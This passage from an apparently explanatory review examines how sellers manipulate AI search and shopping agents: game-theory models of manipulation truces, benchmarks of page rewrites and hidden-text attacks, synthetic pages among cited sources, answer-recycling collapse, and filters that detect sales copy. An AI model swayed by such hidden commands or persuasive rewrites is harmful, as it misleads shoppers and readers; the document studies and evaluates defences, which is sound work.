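$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{14-10}{14-7} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

A seller that breaks the truce gains an extra 4 once and then loses 3 every month. With a discount factor of 0.5, those future losses are worth 3 today, so manipulating gives the seller a net gain. With a discount factor of 0.6, they are worth 4.5, so it gives a net loss.

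The threat deters manipulation only if the rival notices quickly. Most companies value next month's profit at far more than the 57 cents on the dollar that restraint requires, but if the rival takes two months to respond, the manipulator earns 14 twice and the minimum rises to 76 cents. AI answers also vary so much from run to run that a maker who loses recommendations may not know whether a rival is responsible.

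A milder punishment also works less well. Suppose the rival retaliates for only one month while the maker that broke the truce goes back to being honest. That maker gains 4 and then loses 5 a month later, so the discount factor must be at least 0.8 for the truce to hold. A high discount factor makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two makers who expect each other to manipulate will both do so, because a maker that stays honest while its rival manipulates earns only 5.

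### Uncertain success, cost and a shrinking market

The numbers in the table assume that manipulation always works and has a fixed result. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, replaces them with three quantities. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* per round. A lone manipulator who succeeds takes the whole market, and one who fails keeps half. If both sellers succeed in the same round, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction *β* of its size, because the answers are worse and users trust them less. Permanent retaliation can then sustain restraint when

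$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

The cost *c* is a fraction of the market's value per round, which is set to 1. A higher cost or a more severe loss of trust makes restraint easier, but the effect of the success rate is less obvious. The next table applies Hu's formulas to a market worth $100,000 a month, with a manipulation cost of $2,000 a month, a discount factor of 0.6 and a market that shrinks to 40% of its size when both sellers succeed.

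| Chance that manipulation works | Extra profit in the first month | Later losses, in today's money | Net gain from breaking the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 | $3,450 | −$450 |
| 30% | $13,000 | $7,050 | $5,950 |
| 56% | $26,000 | $17,100 | $8,900 |
| 80% | $38,000 | $31,800 | $6,200 |
| 100% | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |

The first month's extra profit from manipulation rises in proportion to the success rate. The market shrinks only when both sellers' attempts succeed, so the later losses from shrinkage rise with the square of the rate. The immediate profit grows faster than the damage at low rates but more slowly at high rates, which makes manipulation most tempting at intermediate rates. If a defence reduced the success rate from 100% to 56%, sellers would have a reason to break a truce they would otherwise have kept.

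Hu also considers a defence that caps the success rate and lets sellers choose any rate below the cap. In this example, a cap of 80% has no effect, because sellers prefer 56% anyway. A cap of 30% makes manipulation less profitable but still worthwhile, and restraint becomes the better choice only at about 11% or less. If weak attempts cost almost nothing, even a very low cap may not be enough. Raising the cost works better here, since at about $5,600 a month manipulation would not pay at any success rate.

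A weak point in the result about ceilings is that Hu's formula always gives both sellers the same success rate, so a seller who settles for 56% also faces a rival who succeeds only 56% of the time. If each seller chose its own rate at a fixed cost, both would pick the highest one allowed. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 80% would then be counterproductive, because it would raise the gain from breaking the truce from zero to $6,200.

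When sellers differ, whether restraint can last depends on the seller with the most to gain from manipulation. That may be the seller with the best technique, the lowest cost or the least reason to care about the future. For example, an established headphone brand might hold back to protect its reputation, but a shop that expects to close within a year has little to lose.

Hu's extension to more than two sellers is less reliable. Hu concludes that having many manipulators can make restraint easier to sustain, because each one gains less. But the extension's formula gives a manipulator a share of the winnings even when its own attempt fails, and for two sellers it does not match Hu's two-seller formula.

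Hu did not test the model on an engine. The paper takes rough success rates from other work, including 95% to 100% for some of the direct attacks by Nestaas and colleagues, and at most about 25% on Bing when the hidden text was on a different page from the product. The paper has no measured value for how much the market shrinks, so its thresholds are illustrative and should not be read as estimates for any real market.

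### What happens as adoption rises

The game assumes that manipulation works. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting a page without adding hidden commands often doesn't work. The benchmark contains about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. For retail goods, video games and books, a model saw about ten descriptions and recommended five products. For web questions, news and debates, it wrote an answer with citations. The researchers measured how much earlier the model cited a document after a rewrite.

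According to Martinez, only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendation. Several rewrites made the model cite the document later. The gains in the founding GEO experiment are compatible with these results because that experiment counted the words an answer drew from a page, and a page can supply more words and still be cited third. Martinez could also have missed small improvements, since the debate domain had only 142 questions. Still, a seller who pays for one of these methods may see no benefit.

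Puerto and colleagues varied the adoption rate, the share of competing sources that had been optimized. As it rose, the average gain for optimized sources shrank. Moving a document higher in the context had a much larger effect than rewriting it, but that gain also shrank as adoption rose.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If an answer cites five pages, their average position is third, however well they are written. One page can move from fourth to second, but if all five are rewritten, their average improvement must be zero. The decline therefore can't show whether the rewriting made the answers better or worse.

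Stopping may still hurt a seller even as the gain from optimizing falls. Puerto and colleagues compared each page's position with its position before anyone had optimized. But a seller whose rivals have already rewritten their pages must choose between rewriting now and leaving its page as it is. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both comparisons.

The researchers used the GEO-Bench queries, which come with five pages each, and had a model rewrite up to four of the target page's rivals. These rewrites added quotations, followed AutoGEO's rules, or used a random combination of 15 strategies. The researchers then rewrote the target page and measured its position-adjusted share of the answer. The table's last column averages the results for zero to four rewritten rivals, which correspond to adoption rates from 0% to 80%. The open model gpt-oss-120b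 generated the answers.

| What the target page did | Share when no rival had rewritten | Average share across adoption rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Added quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Added statistics | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Followed AutoGEO's rules | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Used a combination chosen by reading the rivals | 32.6% | 29.9% |

At 80% adoption, pages that used a single strategy had a smaller share than the 20.0% that an untouched page received when nobody had optimized. Untouched pages also lost share. Their average implies that they had only about 16% at 80% adoption, if their decline was steady. Adding statistics was worth 3.1 percentage points when no rival had rewritten and 3.7 on average across the adoption rates. The incentive to rewrite did not weaken as more rivals did it, even though the gain looked smaller when measured against the seller's original share.

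This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the sellers can't all lose visibility, because the five shares add up to 100%. When all five pages have been rewritten, their average share is still 20%. A page with only one strategy ends up below that because some of its rivals use stronger methods. However, the sellers can all lose the money they spend on rewriting.

The method in the last row is designed to keep a seller ahead by responding to competitors. Sourirajan and colleagues used training queries to search for strong combinations among the 32,768 possible ones, then trained a small language model to choose a combination after reading the query and all five pages. The model's input did not include the number of pages that had been optimized. The method's share fell by 11.4% as adoption rose from zero to 80%, the slowest decline of any method tested.

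However, the rivals used other methods. If all five sellers bought the same competitor-aware tool, their average share would return to 20%. Nobody has tested whether the tool would then keep changing its advice. The test also gave the model every page, so it doesn't measure any losses at retrieval.

### Whether publishers ever stop adjusting

Real publishers can respond to one another many times. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether this process settles down. In the model, each page is a point in space, and pages closer together have more similar content. Each publisher starts with its preferred page and is penalized for moving away from it.

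The engine's answer is another point, somewhere between the average of the pages it uses and its prior belief. The engine then divides credit among the publishers, giving more to those whose pages are closer to the answer. A publisher's payoff is its share of the credit minus the cost of its edits. Publishers edit one at a time, making any change that improves their own payoff, and the process settles when no publisher can gain by editing again.

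Dekel and colleagues compare three rules for dividing the credit. Winner-takes-all gives all of it to the page closest to the answer. The softmax rule gives each page a share that falls exponentially with its distance from the answer, as in the choice model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents. The linear rule gives each page a share that depends linearly on how much closer it is than its rivals are on average. The table combines their proofs with simulations of five publishers, each run for up to 1,000 rounds.

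| How the engine divides credit | If it uses every publisher's page | If it uses only the pages closest to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Rarely settled | Rarely settled |
| Softmax | Always settled in the main simulations, but with no guarantee | Settled less often, with no guarantee |
| Linear | Guaranteed to settle | Settled less often, with no guarantee |

When the winner takes all, publishers keep changing their pages. Suppose two headphone makers compete for one recommendation. The one that is behind edits its page until it is slightly closer to the answer than its rival's, and wins the recommendation. The other then does the same. These edits take both pages further from what the makers wanted, until one maker decides the recommendation isn't worth it and restores its original page. The winner can then move its own page back toward the one it wanted, which gives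 the loser a reason to try again.

The linear rule prevents such cycles if the engine uses every page. A single overall score then rises by exactly as much as the editing publisher's payoff. Because the score has a maximum, publishers who ignore very small gains must eventually stop editing. The proof fails when the engine uses only some of the pages, as most web search does, because a small edit can then push a page in or out of the answer. The guarantee is therefore more relevant to a niche market with a few known sources.

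The results for softmax may also be too optimistic for real engines. In the main simulations, a page that matched the answer perfectly could get at most 2.7 times as much credit as the worst possible match. Dekel and colleagues report that their findings held with other settings, but they also prove that a sharper version of the rule can lead to endless edits. Some real choices are very sharp, as in Vishwakarma and colleagues' experiment, where models almost always cited a relevant review before an irrelevant one.

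Users don't necessarily benefit when the competition settles down. Winner-takes-all gave them more relevant answers and citations in most of the simulations, although it led publishers to make extreme edits. It gave less relevant answers than the other two rules when the answer depended entirely on the publishers' pages and not at all on the engine's own knowledge. To choose among the rules, an engine's operator would have to weigh the burden on publishers against users' needs.

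The model measures relevance only by distance, so a false page and a true one can occupy the same point, and the simulations can't show whether repeated editing makes the web more accurate. Dekel and colleagues also simulated the edits by moving points instead of having anyone rewrite text.

### Moving shares and adding information

Competition between sellers can help or harm buyers even when the sellers' average share of purchases stays the same. Suppose four equally popular pairs of headphones each get 25% of an agent's purchases. If all four makers add "best-selling" to their listings, the agent learns nothing from the phrase, which loses any meaning it had. If all four publish their measured battery life with noise cancelling on, the average share is still 25%. But a shopper who cares about battery life can now get the pair with the longest, and its maker gains sales because its product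 suits that shopper better.

A study that measures only shares or positions would find an average gain of zero in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by checking whether the buyer got a better product or the reader got a better answer. The table shows how far the evidence on competing sellers allows this check.

| Study | What it can show about competition | Whether it can show that users are better or worse off |
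|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues | Sellers can all lose recommendations | Only partly: the engine may give no recommendation, but the products were invented and none was known to be better |
| Hu | When a truce could last under stated assumptions | No: the model assumes the damage to the market |
| Puerto and colleagues | Gains in position shrink as adoption rises | No: one page's better position is another's worse one |
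| Sourirajan and colleagues | Untouched pages lose share to rewritten ones | Only with no rewritten rivals |
| Dekel and colleagues | Which rules let publishers settle | Only relevance, not truth |

The answer scores from Sourirajan and colleagues suggest that the two effects can occur together. When their method rewrote one page, a model's score for how well the answers covered key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48, but the score for faithfulness to the original sources fell from 8.29 to 4.90. The researchers argue that the drop may partly reflect useful additions, because any departure from the original page lowers the score, whether true or false. Their instructions banned invented quotations and sources, but it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the rewriting model followed them.

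Some edits raise a page's share without adding anything to it. Cutting a page to about half its length raised its share from 20.0% to 23.4% with gpt-oss-120b, more than any other single strategy. Faithfulness fell only slightly, to 7.99, and coverage of key points rose to 6.89. A shorter page may be easier for a model to use. If every seller did this, sellers would gain no share on average, but the engine would have less text to process and readers might get somewhat better answers.

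The *Toolflation* experiment described earlier is a better test of the effect on buyers, because every seller could keep rewriting and the researchers knew which tools worked. Buyers did much worse with one of the five seller models and about as well as before with the other four, so the incentive to win customers does not by itself predict whether buyers will do worse.

Martinez recommends testing GEO methods with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of sources optimized, and reporting both how much adopters gain and how the method affects everyone else. A test on headphones could use pairs with known battery life and comfort ratings, let the makers rewrite their listings, and record which pair the agent buys at each adoption rate. Running it once with truthful measurements in the listings and once with empty praise would show how much of the competition helps the shopper.

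## How the web changes when machines write for machines

Competition between sellers also changes the web that everyone else's agents read. A shop can now cheaply publish hundreds of pages of synthetic content (text generated by a language model), and those pages stay online even if they bring in no sales. The shared web could get worse in four ways. Synthetic pages could crowd out others, models could select them over other pages even when they are no better, AI answers could become sources for later answers, and publishers could stop writing once they lose readers to AI engines. On the first, researchers have counted how many of the sources cited by live engines are synthetic. Most of the evidence on the other three comes from laboratory tests, simulations and theory.

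### How many cited pages are synthetic

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, which they ran through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 3,056 pages, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

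The true share could be higher. Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 freshly generated ones. But of 105 articles from sites that journalists had found to be publishing AI-written news, Pangram identified only 72 as AI-written and GPTZero 73. If all 105 were AI-written, Pangram missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and never labeled human writing as AI-written, the true share would be about 23%. However, a detector can't reliably distinguish a page that a model wrote from one whose human author used a model to fix the grammar.

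Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, report much higher figures for ChatGPT alone: 38.9% of the pages it cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for a comparison of products, businesses or places, the kind of question marketers care about most. In June the share was 45.8% for those questions and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve a personal brand. Druck and Smith also counted as AI-generated every page that GPTZero labelled a mixture of human and AI writing, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out Pangram's most doubtful category.

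The choice of detector probably explains less of the gap, since the two detectors gave the same label to 82% of the 105 news articles. AI-generated pages may therefore be several times more common in answers about what to buy than in answers about politics. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, also cite its estimate that people and AI now publish equal numbers of new articles online.

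A high share of synthetic pages doesn't prove that they are pushing out better ones, because an engine may cite an AI-written page when nobody else has answered the question. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Most of the rest came from obscure sites, and two-thirds of the sites with any AI-generated pages had just one. To measure crowding out, researchers would have to remove the synthetic pages from an engine's results and see what replaced them. They would also have to check the pages' facts, which neither study did.

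### Whether models prefer machine-written text

Synthetic pages would spread faster if search systems favoured them. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers that compare meanings often ranked an AI-written passage above a human one that said much the same thing, a tendency they called "source bias". *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how general the bias is, using 13 retrievers and 14 collections that pair human passages with AI-written counterparts.

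The score is the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, with higher positions counting for more. A score of −0.10 means that human passages got 45% of the weight and AI passages 55%. Five of the retrievers were trained on questions paired with relevant passages, and all five favoured AI text in all 14 collections, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34. The other eight gave mixed results. One, BCE, favoured human text in 12 of the 14 collections.

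Huang and colleagues then showed that training can create the preference. They took three retrievers that had not learned from such examples and trained them on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions with the relevant passages marked. One of them, SimCSE, gave human passages 69% of the weight on that collection before training and 47% after.

The researchers think the retrievers learn a shortcut. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be smoother and more predictable than the rest, and so does AI-written text. A retriever that learns what relevant passages usually look like may therefore favour AI writing by accident. But predictability correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, between −0.02 and −0.03, so it can explain only a small part of the preference.

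*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also found that training on MS MARCO makes retrievers favour AI text, but it found that predictability does not explain the bias. Training on another human-written collection, NQ320K, moved retrievers toward human text instead. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the training data, which qualifies the original finding. Huang and colleagues tested only published retrievers, so the results don't show which way a commercial engine is biased.

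A model could also favour synthetic text when it chooses between products. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, using a list of each product's features. Eight models then chose between the human and AI descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers repeated the test with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and also asked a small group of research assistants to choose. The table shows how often each group picked GPT-4's text.

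| Text | Picked by GPT-4 | Range across the eight models | Picked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 88% | 53% to 95% | 28% |
| Paper abstracts | 77% | 52% to 82% | 60% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have chosen them because they were better. That explanation fits the product results less well, since people usually chose the human description. GPT-4's descriptions did about as well when it wasn't told to make them attractive. However, the models showed a much weaker preference for GPT-3.5's text, and all of these models are now old.

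More recently, Druck and Smith tested which pages GPT-5.2 cites when it answers questions from a set of web pages. It cited 9.4% of the AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for page quality. But it cited 38.9% of the articles that Druck and Smith had generated from its own earlier answers. A model may therefore have little preference for machine-written text in general but still strongly favour pages that repeat the answers it would have given anyway.

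### When answers become sources

A blogger might ask ChatGPT for the best headphones under $150 and publish the answer as an article, which ChatGPT later finds and uses to answer another shopper. A headphone maker could start the same loop by publishing a ranking written by a chatbot. The loop can also make a weak claim look well supported. Martinez reviews a 2023 audit of four engines in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers. If someone publishes an unsupported sentence, a later answer can cite that page as support.

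*Spiral of Silence* (2024) was an early study of such loops in systems that answer general questions. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens to accuracy as synthetic pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and ten Google results for each, then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 more articles per question by combining some of the ten originals. They instructed it to act as a search specialist and to work in distinctive keywords from the originals.

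The researchers added these articles one at a time. After each addition, they ranked the pages with either BM25, the word-matching formula described earlier, or GPT-5-nano, which then answered the question from the top ten pages.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
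| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Synthetic pages were overrepresented in the top ten, but the answers were about as accurate as before. Yu and colleagues call this "retrieval collapse" and describe the system as "deceptively healthy". They infer a loss of diversity from the synthetic share rather than measuring it separately. Still, none of the 20 articles used any source beyond the ten originals. If two magazines had tested a pair of headphones and 20 synthetic articles repeated their results, an agent would find 22 pages based on only two tests.

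False pages did less well in a second experiment, in which a model wrote articles without using the originals and replaced facts with plausible errors. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they took 19% of the top ten results with BM25 and less than 0.1% with GPT-5-nano. The answering model almost never cited them, but its accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68% to 66%. The false pages' missing keywords may partly explain their low ranking, so the experiment doesn't prove that rankers can detect false information.

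Druck and Smith measured diversity directly by letting a model's answers return as sources. Their most realistic simulation repeats four steps up to 30 times:

1. GPT-5.2 answers a question ten times, using passages from pages that ChatGPT really cited.
2. It expands one of the answers into an online article, with instructions not to change what the answer says.
3. The article joins the pool of pages.
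4. A search picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool for the next round of answers.

For questions that compare named things, such as brands or restaurants, Druck and Smith call the answers collapsed if all ten name exactly the same ones. In the largest test, with 742 such questions, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end. Across 1,528 simulations, including some with Gemini and Claude, 79.6% ended in collapse. The answers didn't collapse when the researchers left out the new articles.

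The mechanism is like rolling a die ten times and then making a new die from the results. There is a 16% chance that a fair die shows no 2 in ten rolls, in which case the new die can never show one. Similarly, a name that happens to be left out of a published answer is less likely to appear in the next ones. In a simulation where GPT-5.2 named the best streamers on the video site Twitch, xQc went from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who had often been included, disappeared. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different sets of names. A headphone brand that ChatGPT recommends half the time could end up in every answer or in none by chance alone.

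Replacing one of five to ten sources with an article based on the model's answer was enough to start the process. In a simpler version of the simulation, this raised the proportion of collapsed questions from 3% to 23%, compared with 29% when the researchers replaced every source.

These articles had an advantage because they answered the exact question. But even among pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for directness, relevance and organization, it cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the other pages 13.3%. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the model was responding to its own style or to its own answer.

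The simulation leaves out anything that would restore variety. Nobody else publishes new reviews while it runs, and every added article answers the same question. About 40% of the original pages were already AI-written, yet the answers varied widely at first, so those pages alone had not caused a collapse. The study also didn't measure accuracy, and answers that settled on a correct fact would do no harm.

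Druck and Smith do not claim that this is already happening on the web. They collected ChatGPT's citations in January and June but did not compare how varied its answers were on those dates. A shopper who asks once would not notice a collapse, because one answer contains only one list, but many shoppers would all hear about the same few brands.

### Why publishers might stop writing

The loops above recycle existing reviews, so somebody still has to pay for new ones. In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) treats the pages open to AI crawlers as a shared resource, like a fishery, that everyone can use and nobody pays to maintain. The main quantity in his model is the extraction rate *e*, the fraction of a page's value that an engine keeps without sending a visitor back. The rate is 0 for a traditional search engine and 1 for an engine that answers everything itself.

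Each publisher has a quality *θ* between 0 and 1 and decides whether to let the engine in. It stays open as long as

$$r(1-e)\,\theta \;\ge\; \omega\theta - \kappa$$

The left side is the income from the visits that remain, where *r* is the income per unit of quality that full search traffic would bring. On the right, *ω* is the income per unit of quality that subscriptions, licences and direct readers would bring, and *κ* is the fixed cost of closing the site to crawlers.

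Peyronnet's numerical example sets *r* to 1, *ω* to 0.6 and *κ* to 0.3. Suppose these stand for $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000 a year, and the publishers are two headphone review sites, one the best on the web and the other half as good.

| Yearly income | Open, engine keeps 50% | Open, engine keeps 72% | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site | $50,000 | $28,000 | $30,000 |
| Site half as good | $25,000 | $14,000 | $0 |

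In this example, publishers begin to leave the open web once extraction passes 70%, and the best always go first. At 72%, the best site does better by closing, while the weaker one has to stay. These departures lower the average quality of the open web, even if nobody writes a worse page.

Extraction harms the open web in two other ways. Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less new content. They also move toward material that dates quickly, such as live prices, because an engine gets more lasting use out of a durable guide. The volume of useful content *N* then changes according to

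$$\frac{dN}{dt} = n(e)\,N\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - \lambda(e)\,N$$

where *K* is the most content the web can support, *n*(*e*) is the rate at which open publishers can afford to add content, and *λ*(*e*) is the rate at which content loses its value. As extraction rises, *n* falls and *λ* grows. If *n* is larger than *λ*, the open web settles at a smaller but stable size. If it isn't, the open web eventually disappears. In the example, the two rates are equal when extraction reaches 73.8%.

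A single engine that planned for the long run would stay well below that point, because reaching it would end its own supply of pages. Competing engines each extract more than a single engine would. If one of five engines sends more readers back to publishers, it alone bears the loss, but the pages this preserves help all five equally. The first two columns of the table come from Peyronnet's example, and the others follow from his formulas.

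| Number of engines | Extraction rate | Size of the open web, relative to its maximum | Engines' combined payoff, relative to a single engine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 52% | 95% |
| 5 | 69.0% | 36% | 74% |
| 50 | 72.4% | 14% | 27% |

Those engines all care about the future. If they cared only about today's answers, a single engine in the example would stop at 70%, where good publishers start to leave. With three such engines, each would do best by extracting everything, and the open web would disappear. Asking users what they want would not help, because in the model they prefer a direct answer every time they search. In the long run, though, they do best with no more extraction than a single farsighted engine would choose, and usually less.

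Peyronnet chose the percentages as illustrations, so that all the effects would appear. He cites some evidence for individual parts of the model. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews cut daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. About 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million, and large publishers that block them lose traffic. None of this shows that publishers are writing less because of AI answers, and none of these studies measured the extraction rate.

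Counts of crawled pages can't fill that gap. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the network company Cloudflare that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages in mid-2025 for every visitor it sent back. But a crawler may fetch pages that no answer ever uses, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many readers a publisher lost.

The model also fits some publishers much better than others. Wikipedia's volunteer writers don't depend on income from visits. Neither does a headphone maker, since it can sell headphones to someone who never opens its website. If AI answers cut everyone's traffic, independent reviewers would lose their income, while sellers would still have a reason to publish. More of what agents read about headphones would then come from the companies that make them.

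Citations and payments can slow the loss in the model. When the engine keeps 72%, the best review site would stay open if it were paid $2,000 a year, or if links returned another 2% of its value as visits. Payments could also fund new reviews. But payments alone would not stop competing engines from extracting too much, because each engine would still gain from taking more while the others shared the damage.

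Peyronnet cites a less pessimistic 2024 model by Joshua Gans, in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training on users' contributions can raise overall quality. The two models differ on whether contributors lose their reason to write, and theory alone can't settle the question.

### Moltbook, where agents write for agents

Most of the web mixes pages for machines with pages for people, but Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit that opened in late January 2026, is for AI agents only. People may read it but not post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many of its members also work as personal assistants or coding agents, so what they read there could in principle affect what they do for their owners. The site's home page listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those numbers are right, at least 1.3 million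 agents had never written a post, and more if some posted repeatedly.

Promotion appeared quickly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they connect accounts that would otherwise be further apart. The first- and third-ranked accounts both represented Finally Offline, a culture magazine. Others near the top offered to help agents launch crypto tokens, send one another tips or research cryptocurrencies. This suggests that some of the best-connected accounts had something to promote, though it doesn't make them spammers.

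*When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook and describes two organized spam campaigns. That number reflects the variety of abuse, not its frequency. The paper also cites work by Chen and colleagues that found explosive early growth and spam, followed by a decline in engagement. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), agents wrote largely about their own identity in the first three and a half days and often used the phrase "my human".

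It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats all participants as language models, with no human users. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* could not verify that the posts came from autonomous agents and not from people or simple bots. Moltbook checks a digital key when an agent registers, which shows that a program has access but not who decided what it would write.

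*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of keys. The report's title describes Moltbook as a network "Any Human Can Control". A spam campaign on Moltbook may therefore show what people do with agents rather than what agents do on their own. *Form Without Function* also cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the network in March.

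### The case for pages written for machines

Writing for machines doesn't have to make pages worse. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a model judged that 67% of the synthetic articles agreed with the correct answer, compared with 52% of the Google results they were based on. Combining several sources probably filled gaps in individual pages. GPT-5.2 also rated the articles in Druck and Smith's simulation as more direct, thorough and organized than the original pages, and equally accurate. Models gave all of these ratings, but people might agree, since someone who wants to know how long a battery lasts would rather read "22 hours with noise cancelling on" than three paragraphs about the history of headphones.

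However, both sets of articles depended on pages that already existed. A model can summarize ten battery tests more clearly than any of the testers did, but it can't run a new one. A clearer web would still need people who are willing to run tests and can afford to.

Bandara and colleagues argue that agents could also make the web easier to check. Like Druck and Smith, they worry that AI-written pages will become sources for more AI-written pages, a loop they call "epistemic recursion". They propose a new format for agents in which each page would state how closely a person had supervised it and carry a signed record of its sources. An agent that found 22 pages about a pair of headphones could then see that 20 of them relied on the same two tests. It would not have to guess from the style whether a model wrote them, as today's detectors do.

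This is a proposal, and publishers have little reason to volunteer such information now. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages Pangram had flagged and found none that disclosed the use of AI. A signature would also show only who made a claim and where it came from. If the headphone maker signed a page claiming a 40-hour battery life, an agent would know who was responsible for the claim, but someone would still have to time the battery to check it.

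## What engines, marketplaces and regulators can do

Engines and marketplaces cannot test every product claim, such as the battery life of every pair of headphones they list, so most proposed defences look for signs of manipulation in the text. Other proposals would reward sellers for backing up their facts, change what agents receive, or make companies disclose commercial ties.

### Filters that look for sales copy

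In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a seller's gain remains after filtering. (A 2023 benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) They edited 729 descriptions of products and documents, one at a time, and had Llama 3.1 8B rank each edited item against up to nine others. They ran each list in ten random orders and took the median rank to limit order bias.

They then applied two filters. One looked for promotional phrases, such as "best" or "top choice". The other was a language model that judged whether a description was written to influence a ranking system instead of to inform a buyer. The keyword filter flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions, and the researchers set the judge to flag the same share. When a filter flagged an edited description, they restored the original text, so the seller gained nothing. The table converts their scores into average places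 gained on a ten-item list.

| Rewrite | No filter | Judge | Keyword filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles combined | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Added references | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Summary written for a language model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

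Each filter missed edits that the other caught. The judge flagged 74% of the edits with added statistics but only 10% of those with an authoritative tone. The keyword filter flagged 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with statistics. Together they removed most of the gain from four of the six rewrites, but also flagged 10% of the unedited descriptions. In the same tests, garbled text optimized against the ranking model was easy to catch, but fluent text found by repeatedly querying the ranker kept up to 46% of its gain with both filters on.

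Because most listings are probably honest, a filter with a false-positive rate of 6% can flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. Suppose a marketplace has 2,000 listings and sellers have manipulated 100 of them. A filter that catches three-quarters of the manipulated listings and wrongly flags 6% of the honest ones would flag 75 manipulated listings and 114 honest ones.

The rate can also be much higher in a new catalogue. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of the originals in four of their collections, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth. That collection had only 30 items, but the result shows why a marketplace would need to test a filter separately on each kind of product. The benchmark has no honest rewrites, so it can't show how often the judge would flag one, such as a headphone listing to which the maker has added a genuine battery test.

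### What defences cost honest sellers

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model scores each listing on five kinds of persuasion: appeals to authority, popularity claims, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. Ordinary facts, such as a single safety certificate or a plain star rating, should score low. The engine moves a flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and records which kind of persuasion triggered the flag, so the seller can appeal.

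The test compared this defence with two simpler ones, paraphrasing every listing in neutral language and cutting every description to 500 characters. It used 120 shopping queries and long sales arguments that a model had repeatedly revised to raise a product's rank. Of these arguments, 105 had pushed a product into the top three.

| Defence | Successful manipulations blocked | Honest listings changed or demoted | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
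|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 100% | 43 of 1,078 |
| Shorten every listing | 104 of 105 | 100% | 48 of 1,078 |
| Flag persuasive listings | 104 of 105 | 1.6% | 6 of 1,078 |

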